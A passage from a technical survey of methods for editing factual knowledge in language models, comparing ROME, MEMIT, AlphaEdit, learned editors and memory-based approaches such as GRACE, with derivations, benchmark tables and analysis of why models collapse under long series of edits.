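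Pan and colleagues measured how often other facts about the subject survived an edit. Across GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, 37% to 53% survived with ROME and MEMIT, and 84% to 93% with their own method, FiNE. FiNE scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both subject and relation, by how much the neuron's output favours the old answer. It then adjusts the outgoing weights of about 20 neurons per fact. In LLaMA-2 this changes about 97,000 weights, compared with ROME's 45 million.

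Choosing the right neurons seems to explain little of the improvement. Editing random neurons in LLaMA-2 preserved 89.4% of the subject's other facts, compared with 92.6% for the chosen neurons. The choice mattered more when a question used another name for the subject, where using random neurons lowered success from 89.8% to 73.9%. FiNE made the models' text more repetitive than ROME did.

A bigger worry is that FiNE may have shifted the damage to facts about other subjects, which the benchmark hardly tests. Fewer than 1% of its specificity questions asked about a subject other than the edited one. When Pan and colleagues edited the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde, the neurons they selected promoted words such as "India", "Delhi" and "Mumbai". The model's answers about other Indian people's citizenship may depend on the same neurons.

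Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, tested both kinds of damage. They traced the model's processing of the relation to the last relation token, which in "Marco Reus is a citizen of" is "of". Their method, RETS, takes its key there, at layer 36 of GPT-2 XL instead of ROME's layer 18. It also adds a constraint to protect other subjects. The scores for GPT-2 XL, in percent, were:

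| Test | ROME | RETS | RETS without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 96.4 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Other subjects, same relation | 76.0 | 68.6 | 35.1 |
| Same subject, other relations | 41.1 | 78.5 | 86.9 |

A key taken at the subject spreads the edit to the subject's other relations, while a key taken at the relation spreads it to other subjects. The constraint prevents much of the spread to other subjects, but RETS still handles paraphrases far worse than ROME. When these measures are averaged with success on the edited statement, the two methods score about the same, with 78.4 for ROME and 79.7 for RETS. In GPT-J, ROME was slightly ahead, with 81.7 to 80.7.

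Some of this applies only to models that read from left to right. In masked diffusion models such as LLaDA, attention runs in both directions, so every token of the subject can attend to the relation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that every subject position in such a model carries a usable key for the subject and relation together, though the last position still gave the best edits in LLaDA-8B.

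### Several edits to one subject

The shared key causes more trouble when an editor wants to change two facts about the same subject. CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject on average, so it could not show this problem. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S2RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 records about 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject.

Researchers used six methods on three models to compare edits about a single subject with edits that were each about a different subject. ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three methods showed little difference but were less effective overall. In a further test of ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit in a series scored much lower if the last one was about the same subject.

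The keys of two facts about one subject pointed in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity was close to 1). The condition W′k* = v* allows each key only one value. If an editor first changes LeBron James's basketball team in the model from the Lakers to the Warriors and then changes his citizenship, the second edit replaces the value that contained the Warriors.

One solution is to make both changes at once. MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, searches for a single value that gives the right answer for every edited relation of the subject. But Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited this way often failed to give the new fact when a user asked for it in an instruction, although they could still complete the original statement.

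To explain this, they measured two distances in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 200 samples from S2RKE. The first is how much random noise the new value can tolerate before the model loses the right answer more than a tenth of the time. It averaged 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for joint ones, presumably because one vector now has to meet several requirements. The second is how far the edit's output shifts when the user rephrases the request, which was 26.1, slightly more than the joint edits could tolerate.

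The researchers attribute the size of this shift to C. Rephrasing barely changed the keys, which kept a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but multiplying by C⁻¹ magnifies differences along rare directions. In the two-input example, suppose that rephrasing moves the key from (1, 1) to (1, 1.2). The update [0 0; 0.4 1.6] turns this difference of 0.2 into an extra 0.32 in the output, while the update with the identity leaves it at 0.2. If rephrasing moves the key to (1.2, 1) instead, the update with C shrinks the difference to 0.08. So C does harm only if rephrasing moves keys along rare directions. This seems to be the case, since replacing C with the identity reduced the average shift from 26.1 to 17.4.

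C is in the formula to protect other knowledge, but Liu and colleagues argue that it is redundant because the keys of different subjects are already almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.04 in their measurements. Their method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity and searches for the new value using several phrasings of each fact. Both changes helped raise success in Qwen from MEMIT-Merge's 75.5% to 86.7% on questions phrased as instructions, and from 52.8% to 63.8% on paraphrases. The locality score fell slightly, from 63.8% to 63.3%. Results in Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

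RoSE improves the recall of several facts that share a key without giving each fact its own key. But it requires the editor to change all the facts about a subject in one batch, so it doesn't suit updates that arrive one at a time.

### Stable keys and specific keys

All these remedies run into a conflict between generalization, which requires a key that stays the same across contexts, and locality, which requires a key that differs between facts. The relation is part of the context, so a key that doesn't vary with context would be the same for a country's capital and its largest city.

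Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, argue that a similar conflict exists between subjects. They use the term whitened similarity for kᵀC⁻¹k*, the quantity that determines how much of an edit reaches the key k. An edit works under every name for the subject only if the key for each name has a whitened similarity above some minimum, and it leaves unrelated facts intact only if their keys stay below some maximum.

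Suppose that "Republic of Slovenia" receives 0.3 of an edit about "Slovenia", while an unrelated subject receives 0.4. The editor could enlarge the change until 0.3 of it flipped the answer, but the unrelated subject would then receive even more. In the bounds that Yan and colleagues derive, the minimum and the maximum both fall in proportion as v* grows, so a stronger edit doesn't resolve the conflict. The derivation makes the large simplification that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output.

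They then measured keys in LLaMA-2. Rephrasing the subject generally lowered the normalized whitened similarity from 1 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.9. They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys close to those of edited subjects. The nearest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", the name of another basketball star, and the nearest for the BMW Z3 ended in "The Toyota Celica".

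These collisions don't quite prove the conflict, because Yan and colleagues report the rephrasings on a normalized scale and the collisions on a raw one, so we can't tell how often an unrelated key lies closer than a rephrased name. The collisions still weaken the case for dropping C. An average similarity of 0.04 between subjects still allows a few very close pairs, and an editor who changes a fact about Jordan will care about Bryant more than about the average subject. But Yan and colleagues measured similarity with C included, so an edit without C might collide with different subjects.

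ROME's failures in LLaMA-2 fit the argument. Its edits succeeded on all the original prompts, but on only 61% of prompts that used another name for the subject and 90% of prompts that came after a long unrelated text. The success rate was 13% when the researchers shuffled the tokens of the subject's name, though it isn't clear that a model should recognize "ia Sloven" as Slovenia.

ROME adds to the old weights instead of replacing them, so the old answer can return when the edit has too little effect on a rephrased question. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives direct evidence that the old facts survive. A single mask, applied to the same weight positions for every fact, reversed more than 80% of the ROME and MEMIT edits used to find it and 70% of others. According to the paper, the edits redirect the model's attention so that it no longer retrieves the old fact.

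Yan and colleagues' remedy, REP, adds a small trained module that moves the keys of a subject's different names towards k*, and a gate that leaves other keys unchanged. With ROME in LLaMA-2, success on rephrased names rose from 61.0% to 88.0% for names used in training the module, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. Locality fell from 96.1% to 94.6%. REP therefore reduces the conflict, but the improvement is only about half as large for new names, and each edit needs extra training and an extra component in the network.

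REP also does not separate different facts about one subject, because it pulls all the subject's names towards the same key. In November 2026, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* still listed interference between edits to the same subject as an open problem and called for methods that take the relation and the context into account.

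## Writing many edits, and why models break down

ROME writes one fact at a time, but keeping a language model up to date can take thousands of corrections, and repeating ROME for each one doesn't work. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to write 10,000 real facts into GPT-J one after another. The edited model answered 21.0% of questions about those facts correctly, down from 26.4% before editing. Its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

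Their new method, MEMIT, wrote the same 10,000 facts in one batch. It scored 96.7% on the edited questions, 89.7% on paraphrases and 26.6% on unrelated questions, so GPT-J could evidently store that many new facts. But MEMIT also eventually breaks models when the edits are made in a long series, and researchers disagree about why.

### How MEMIT writes a batch

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the main difference between the two methods. ROME requires the edited layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT only asks for a small squared error. Let the columns of K₀ and V₀ be the old keys and values, and those of K₁ and V₁ the new ones. MEMIT minimizes

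‖W′K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − V₁‖²

As in the derivation of ROME, the old weights satisfy W K₀K₀ᵀ = V₀K₀ᵀ. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting this equation gives

W′ = W + R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C = K₀K₀ᵀ, and R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the gaps between the new values and the layer's current outputs.

For a single edit, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by q/(1 + q), where q = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. In the two-input example used for ROME, q was 1.25, so MEMIT would move the output five-ninths of the way, from (1, 1) to about (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3). The scale of C, which made no difference in ROME, sets the balance between old and new facts in MEMIT. If C were ten times larger, the output would move one-ninth of the way.

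MEMIT also divides the work among several layers, because smaller changes to each matrix tend to do less damage. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the residual stream's state after layer 8, at the subject's last token.
2. The formula changes layer 3 so that it supplies a sixth of the gap between the current state and z.
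3. The method runs the model again, because the change to layer 3 alters the keys in later layers. It measures the remaining gap and gives layer 4 a fifth of it.
4. It continues in this way up to layer 8, which gets everything that remains.

If every layer hit its target, each would close a sixth of the original gap. When one falls short, the layers after it make up the difference.

### AlphaEdit and the null space

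MEMIT's objective trades old facts against new ones, so every batch can sacrifice a little of what the model knew. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off. Suppose that the keys an editor wants to preserve never use certain input directions. Let P be the matrix that keeps an input's component along those directions and deletes the rest, so that PK₀ = 0. Then for any update Δ,

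(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

The layer's outputs for the preserved keys do not change at all, whatever Δ is. The unused directions form the null space of the preserved keys. AlphaEdit finds them as the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero, and if these are the columns of a matrix Û, then P = ÛÛᵀ. The method then chooses Δ to minimize

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term writes the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of Kₚ.

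After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edited statements and 94.2% on paraphrases, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. But on other subjects, AlphaEdit scored 67.9%, compared with 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT also depends on the model, since in GPT-J MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edited statements and 95.5% on paraphrases.

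The drop on other subjects is possible because the guarantee is only approximate. For one thing, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01 as unused. The total squared change in the preserved outputs is then

‖ΔPK₀‖² = Σ λᵢ‖Δuᵢ‖² ≤ 0.01 · ‖ΔP‖²

where the sum runs over the directions uᵢ that P keeps, with eigenvalues λᵢ. This is small for one edit, but it grows with the square of the update's size.

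A bigger weakness is that K₀, like the keys behind ROME's C, is only a sample from Wikipedia. For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by ΔPk, which is guaranteed to be zero only if Pk = 0. Some real keys must have a nonzero Pk, because the edit can have an effect only if the edited subject's own key has a component in the null space. That subject is an ordinary name, so other names probably have such a component too. If the sample captured every direction the layer uses, edits would have no effect.

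Earlier edits have even less protection, because the third term is a penalty and not a constraint. Suppose that a new edit and an old one have the same key after projection, with squared length p², and that the new edit calls for a change r. The minimum then moves the output for both keys by

r · p² / (1 + 2p²)

which is less than half of r. The new fact gets less than half the change it needs, and the old one moves by the same amount. Two facts about one subject come close to this case, since their keys are nearly identical.

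### Two phases of failure

A single edit rarely ruins a model. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, made single edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and then reversed each with a second edit. In most cases both steps barely changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. ROME caused a few sudden collapses, while MEMIT caused none.

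*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that GPT-J degrades in two phases over a long series of edits. At first, edits increasingly affect other facts, and then the model fails abruptly. MEMIT's gradual phase lasted much longer than ROME's, and its abrupt failures coincided with jumps in the distance between the edited and original weights.

### Growing weights

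One explanation for collapse is that editing makes a few matrices too large for the rest of the network. A matrix's size is usually measured by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET). The norm of the edited matrices always rose, while the other matrices stayed the same.

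An update could in principle shrink a matrix. But

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩

and the last term, which measures how far the update lines up with the existing weights, should be close to zero if the two have little to do with each other. This is probably why the norm keeps growing.

The growth affects later layers too. After 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, the residual stream's vectors at layer 40 had shrunk to roughly half their original length. They had also moved, so simple classifiers that could distinguish the original model's layers almost perfectly now misclassified one layer's vectors as another's.

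Norm growth alone can't be the whole problem, because Llama-2's norms also rose during further pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, without harm. Gupta and colleagues think that growth was harmless because all the matrices grew together. If so, the harm from editing comes from an imbalance between edited and unedited layers. They observed that norms rose as performance fell, which doesn't show that one caused the other. ENCORE, a follow-up method designed for long series of edits, limits norm growth.

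### Damage to the dominant directions

Another explanation is that the edits disturb the matrix's dominant directions, which are those with the largest singular values σᵢ in the decomposition W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, studied these directions in the MLP matrices of Llama 3 8B. When they kept only the largest components, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model retained about 62.6% of its original performance on a set of language-understanding tests.

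The researchers then split the components into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum, and added random disturbances of equal total size to one group at a time. Disturbing the top groups sharply lowered performance, while disturbing the bottom three had little effect. The design may exaggerate this contrast because the top groups contain fewer directions, so each direction receives a larger share of the disturbance.

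Real edits had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. Performance held for about ten rounds and then fell. By round 20, both the edits and the model's general abilities had almost completely failed, and the leading singular directions were nearly perpendicular to their original positions. However, the dominant part of the matrix as a whole drifted sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling, so the drift could be partly a symptom of the collapse.

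### Amplification in low-variance directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, look for the weak point at the opposite end of the spectrum, and in the activations instead of the weights. They collect a layer's hidden states for n inputs, subtract the average, and take the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. Along each direction uₖ, the states typically vary by σₖ/√n. If an edit changes a hidden state by Δh, the component along uₖ is cₖ = uₖᵀΔh. The relative change is

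R_k = √n|c_k| / σ_k

An R_k of 1 means the edit moves the state along this direction by as much as the state normally varies. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100,000 inputs, the singular values ranged from 302.6 down to 0.00000755. A change of 0.001 would give an R_k of about 0.001 along the first direction and about 42,000 along the last.

Over a series of edits, the components add up. If T edits are coherent, meaning that each pushes the state the same way along uₖ by an average of ε, then

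R_k(T) ≈ √n · Tε / σ_k = T · R_k(1)

In the worst case, the relative change thus grows linearly with the number of edits, T. If the pushes had random signs, they would partly cancel, and the change would grow only as about √T.

The theory assumes that hidden states vary far less along some directions than others, which the researchers call dimensional collapse, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed while the edits accumulate.

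The researchers' measurements only partly support these assumptions. The smallest singular values are indeed tiny, but the researchers still counted 3,099 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in layer 10. The low-variance directions also drift quickly during sequential editing, so linear growth can describe only a short series of edits. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse than their formula predicts.

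It is also unclear whether a large R_k does any harm. A change of 0.001 in a direction that the model barely uses may not matter to later layers, even if it is large relative to the normal variation in that direction. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and do not assume that low-variance directions carry meaning.

Their averages also need careful reading. In layer 5 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one AlphaEdit edit produced an average R_k of 337 across 4,096 directions, but the largest value, 1.38 million, is enough to produce that average on its own. In Llama 3.1, the average change in the hidden state was the same for AlphaEdit, MEMIT and ROME at several layers (for example, 1.79 at layer 10 and 9.00 at layer 30). This is hard to explain if the figures reflect only what each method did.

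Higher R_k was correlated with lower reliability for MEMIT (rank correlation −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but R_k and reliability both change as edits accumulate. The correlation was weak for AlphaEdit (−0.20).

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite, since disturbing the weakest components of the weights did little harm. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the directions of a weight matrix differ from those of the activations it produces. But their experiments are better evidence about what causes collapse, because they disturbed the directions and measured the effect on performance.

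### Sequential editing under realistic conditions

Ren and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than their theory. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the earlier words of the correct answer as it predicts each next word. This can make an edit look more successful than it is. Ren and colleagues instead let the models write their own answers and used another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge them. Its judgments matched human judgments on 96% of a sample of 250 answers.

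They compared methods that change weights with SCR, a retrieval baseline that leaves the model alone and adds relevant facts from a text store to the prompt. After the full series of ZsRE edits, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, were:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.70 | 2.40 | 14.26 | 3.68 |
| ROME and MEMIT (same scores) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
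| AlphaEdit | 69.49 | 55.50 | 8.38 | 8.58 |
| SCR | 84.40 | 75.56 | 16.03 | 46.41 |

ROME's reliability fell from 80% for single edits to 43% after 20 edits and 2% after 50. MEMIT's was still 71% after 500 edits but fell to zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit's declined slowly, from 83% to 69%.

The locality score counts correct answers to unrelated questions, most of which the unedited model gets wrong. That model scores 14.26, whereas it would score 100 if locality measured agreement with its own answers. AlphaEdit's score of 8.38 therefore means it lost about 40% of the correct answers, which is serious but much less than the score alone suggests. A stricter check compared answers word for word with the unedited model's, and only 1.3% of AlphaEdit's answers matched exactly, compared with 46% of SCR's. That check also counts harmless rewording as damage.

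The researchers repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. ROME's reliability fell from 36% for single edits to 1% after sequential edits, while AlphaEdit's rose from 43% to 46% and SCR's from 85% to 90%. The unedited model scored only 15.5% on locality, the same as SCR, and AlphaEdit scored 8% after sequential edits.

Reasoning models can also start from an edited answer and then reason their way to a different one. One edit made "Dagobert" the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert", then misidentified Eteocles as a Frankish prince and ended with Clovis I.

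AlphaEdit preserved mathematical reasoning. Across five sets of maths problems, the model averaged 53.5% before editing and 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. With ROME, the average was 50.7% after ten edits and zero after 100. These results differ greatly between algorithms, although Ren and colleagues conclude that the decline in core abilities is "largely independent of the specific editing algorithm".

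AlphaEdit is sensitive to its settings. Its reliability after sequential edits to Llama 3.1 fell from 66.7% to 37.2% when the weight of the term that keeps updates small was lowered from 10 to 1. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, reliability was close to zero with either setting.

SCR leads, but it answers more slowly because it has to search its store for every question. With 1,000 stored facts, a query took about 1.75 seconds, compared with 0.83 for the AlphaEdit model. AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds to make each edit, while SCR needed almost no time.

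Ren and colleagues also gave SCR's retrieved facts to the AlphaEdit model. After the full series of edits, reliability was 81.9%, slightly below the 84.4% for SCR with the unedited model, but portability was only 26.8%, compared with 46.4%. The edited model had apparently become worse at reasoning from facts in its prompt, a decline that did not show up in the maths tests after 100 edits.

### Protecting the model during editing

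If damage to the dominant directions causes collapse, then keeping edits away from those directions should prevent it. Zhang and colleagues built this into REVIVE, which can be added to other editing methods. It writes each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions,

Δ = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

and sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever uᵢ or vⱼ is one of the dominant directions. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT with REVIVE still had an 83.45% success rate on the edited questions after 10,000 sequential ZsRE edits. The researchers also tested series of up to 20,000.

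REVIVE shifts edits into the weaker directions of the weights, so its success is further evidence that changing these directions does relatively little harm. AlphaEdit also writes along input directions in which the preserved keys barely vary, and it lasted longer than ROME and MEMIT in Ren and colleagues' tests.

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) addresses two local problems: UnderEdit, where an edit fails to insert the new fact, and OverEdit, where an edit changes neighbouring facts.

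To reduce UnderEdit, they repeat the edit, finding a new target state each time, until the model predicts the new answer about as well as it would with that target state in place. MEMIT's least-squares formula shows why repetition helps. In the two-input example, the first edit covers five-ninths of the distance to a fixed target, and each repeat covers five-ninths of what remains, so four edits would cover 96%. But the total update then approaches ROME's, which disturbs other keys more. The results in GPT-2 XL fit this explanation: four rounds of MEMIT raised the share of edited prompts with the right top answer from 79.0% to 99.7%, while accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 75.0% to 68.7%.

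To reduce OverEdit, Baghel and colleagues include a neighbouring fact in the search for the target state. For example, when an edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad, the search also rewards the model for still naming Apple as the producer of the iPhone 11. This reduced OverEdit by up to 6 percentage points.

### Fine-tuning as an editor

Fine-tuning results depend on how researchers run it, though editing studies have often used it as a weak baseline. In the original MEMIT experiment, fine-tuning on all 10,000 facts reached 69.6% on the edited questions, compared with 21.0% for ROME. Meng and colleagues thought fine-tuning probably did better because it applied its objective only once, instead of once for each fact.

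LocFT-BF, a method from 2026, follows the same approach. It trains a single MLP matrix on the whole set of edits, in small shuffled batches and over several passes. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) compared LocFT-BF with other methods on 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. On ZsRE, LocFT-BF beat AlphaEdit on reliability (99.9% to 83.4%), generalization (89.2% to 74.8%) and locality (51.2% to 36.1%). The model's average on five general tests stayed at 62.1% with LocFT-BF but fell to 35.3% with AlphaEdit.

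CounterFact was harder:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.87 | 1.18 | 100.00 | 62.11 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.33 | 59.40 | 15.80 | 25.46 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.77 | 55.83 | 1.87 | 41.92 |
| KLOD | 99.70 | 47.37 | 44.75 | 60.77 |

Here locality does measure agreement with the unedited model, and LocFT-BF left almost none of it. AlphaEdit preserved maths ability after 100 edits, but its result on the general tests suggests that this may not last through 3,000.

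Jeong and colleagues attribute LocFT-BF's poor locality to cross-entropy, the standard training loss. Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a higher probability for the new answer even when the model is already almost certain of it, and it doesn't limit how training rearranges the probabilities of all the other words. Their alternative, KLOD, stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85%. It also uses two KL penalties to keep other predictions close to the original model's. The first covers the relative probabilities of all the other words at the answer's position, and the second covers every prediction earlier in the prompt.

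On answers to unrelated prompts, KLOD reduced the KL divergence from the original model to 1.13, compared with 10.14 for LocFT-BF. That is still a large shift, since changing the odds from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.51. KLOD generalized less well than LocFT-BF in Llama 3, but in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it did better on both generalization (68.1% vs. 55.2%) and locality (29.5% vs. 8.1%).

Jeong and colleagues measured reliability and generalization with teacher forcing, so these figures are not comparable with Ren and colleagues' scores. Jeong's group also calls its setting sequential, although LocFT-BF and KLOD train on all 3,000 edits together, while AlphaEdit received them in batches of 100. To use this kind of fine-tuning for corrections that arrive over several months, an editor would have to keep every past edit and train on the whole list again whenever new corrections arrived.

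## Learned editors and knowledge kept in added memory

ROME and MEMIT calculate each weight change with a formula that researchers derived by hand. Some researchers instead train a second network to produce the change. Others leave the model's weights unchanged and put the new knowledge in an added memory, which the model reads as it runs. An added memory makes it easy to add, inspect and delete single items, but a model can often do little with a stored item except repeat it.

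### Training a network to edit

Fine-tuning on one correction starts from a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the new answer more likely. Following it directly tends to break other answers. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained an editor network to turn the gradient into a safer change. Over many practice edits, their method, KnowledgeEditor, learns to

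minimize Σ L(θ′; x̂, a) subject to C(θ, θ′) ≤ m

where θ and θ′ are the model's weights before and after the edit. L is the loss on the new answer a, summed over the question and its paraphrases x̂. C is the total KL divergence between the two models' predictions on other questions, and m is the limit on it. Whenever the editor succeeds on more than 90% of practice edits, the researchers lower m by a fifth.

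KnowledgeEditor reads the question, the old answer and the new answer as text. For each weight matrix, it then outputs a number s between 0 and 1 and two rank-one matrices, A and B, which give the change

ΔW = s · (A ⊙ ∇L + B)

Here ∇L is the gradient and ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. In one example, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, and it still gave Moscow as the capital of Russia.

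*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, whose editor takes the gradient itself as input. This seems impractical at first because the gradient is so large. For a layer with d = 10,000 inputs and as many outputs, and therefore 100 million weights, even a linear editor that turned the gradient into a rank-one change would need 2d³, or two trillion, parameters.

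But the gradient for a single token has a simple structure. Suppose the layer computes z = Wu, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight W_ij affects only the output z_i, in proportion to the input u_j, so

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i u_j, or ∇L = δuᵀ

For a single token, the gradient is a rank-one matrix, fully described by two vectors, u and δ, with 20,000 numbers in total. For a longer text, it is a sum of such matrices, one per token. MEND's editor replaces each pair (u, δ) with a new pair (ũ, δ̃) and subtracts a multiple of Σ δ̃ũᵀ from the weights. ROME's update has the same form, but MEND learns how to produce the two vectors.

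The editor initially passes the gradient through unchanged, so its first edits are ordinary fine-tuning steps. Training then rewards the editor when the edited model gives the new answer to a paraphrase, and penalizes KL divergence from the original model on unrelated inputs.

In a question-answering model with 139 million parameters, KnowledgeEditor and MEND both succeeded on 98% of edits. In GPT-J, where each edit changed the next ten tokens of a Wikipedia passage, KnowledgeEditor succeeded on 1% and MEND on 88%. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that KnowledgeEditor failed because A and B are rank-one however long the text is, while the rank of MEND's change grows by one with each token. After MEND edited another model to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, that model also wrongly named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf.

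MEND makes several edits at once by adding up their separate changes. In the small question-answering model, its success rate fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits. Making many edits one after another causes a further problem, because both editors learn to edit the model's original weights. Mazzia and colleagues explain that MEND gradually loses its ability to edit as the weights move away from their original values. MALMEN, a later editor, avoids some of this loss by writing thousands of facts together.

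*HiEdit* (2026) builds on RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train an editor on whole series of edits, so that the editor also practises on weights it has already changed. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, add a second network that decides which layers to change for each fact. It reads the two gradient vectors from every candidate layer, scores the layers and selects the highest-scoring ones. Its reward is

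r(selected layers) − r(all layers)

where r is higher if the model gives the new answer, keeps recent edits and preserves its predictions on unrelated inputs with small weight changes. The network therefore earns a positive reward only if editing some of the layers works better than editing all of them. HiEdit beat RLEdit by 8.48% on average while changing half as many layers per edit.

Wang and colleagues justify choosing layers separately for each fact by assuming that the model stores different facts in different layers. Hase and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that an edit works best where the fact is stored. HiEdit doesn't rely on edits working best there, though, because its reward measures how well an edit works. Some of the gain may also come from changing fewer weights.

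### A codebook of corrections

An added store needs a rule for deciding which inputs an edit applies to. Mitchell and colleagues tested a simple rule that saves the average hidden state of the edited question and gives the stored answer to any input within a fixed distance of it. With a well-chosen distance, the rule worked on more than 99% of edits to a question-answering model. Halving the distance reduced success to 70%, and doubling it lowered accuracy on other questions by 22 points.

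*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRACE, a method that stores edits in a codebook attached to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (the activation that entered the layer when the model made the mistake), a value (a vector that leads the later layers to the right answer) and its own adjustable radius. When the model runs, GRACE finds the key nearest to the layer's input. If the input lies within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the layer runs as usual.

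Suppose that new entries start with a radius of 1, and that the nearest existing key also has a radius of 1. GRACE handles a new correction in one of three ways:

1. If the correction is more than 2 away from that key, it gets its own entry. GRACE finds the value with 100 steps of gradient descent.
2. If it is 1.5 away and has the same answer as the existing entry, GRACE enlarges the existing radius to 2.
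3. If it is 1.5 away and has a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to 0.75, so that they no longer overlap.

In a 60-million-parameter model, GRACE stored 1,000 corrections under 137 keys. The model then scored 0.96 on the edited questions, and its score on its original test fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. When the researchers corrected false sentences in biographies written by a language model, 1,392 edits took 1,341 keys, because nearly every correction was a different sentence.

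WISE stores edits in a side copy of a layer rather than in a list. Editing changes only the copy, and a router sends each input through either the copy or the original layer. As edits accumulate, WISE adds further parameters and merges them. This design protects the original layer as long as the router chooses correctly, but edits that share side weights can still interfere with one another. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) expect the growing number of parameters to eventually hurt performance.

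### Addresses inside a layer

Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, put the decision about where an edit applies inside an MLP layer. Each edit i has an address vᵢ, which detects the inputs it should affect, and a vector uᵢ, which carries the new answer. The layer's output becomes

Wh + Σ gᵢ(h) uᵢ, with gᵢ(h) = φ(αᵢ(vᵢᵀh̄ − τᵢ))

where h is the layer's input and h̄ is the same vector scaled to length one. The function φ acts as a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold τᵢ, and αᵢ sets how steeply. An ordinary rank-one edit affects every input that overlaps at all with its reading direction. ALOE's gate is exactly zero well below the threshold, so a small overlap has no effect.

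ALOE builds the edits in four steps:

1. It learns the addresses from paraphrases, which should open the gate, and from unrelated inputs and questions about the same subject with a different relation, which should not.
2. It adjusts the addresses to the hidden states that occur while the model writes its own text, since these differ from the states on prepared prompts.
3. It sets the thresholds to separate each edit's inputs from the closest wrong ones.
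4. It fits all the vectors uᵢ together, because some gates may still open at the same time.

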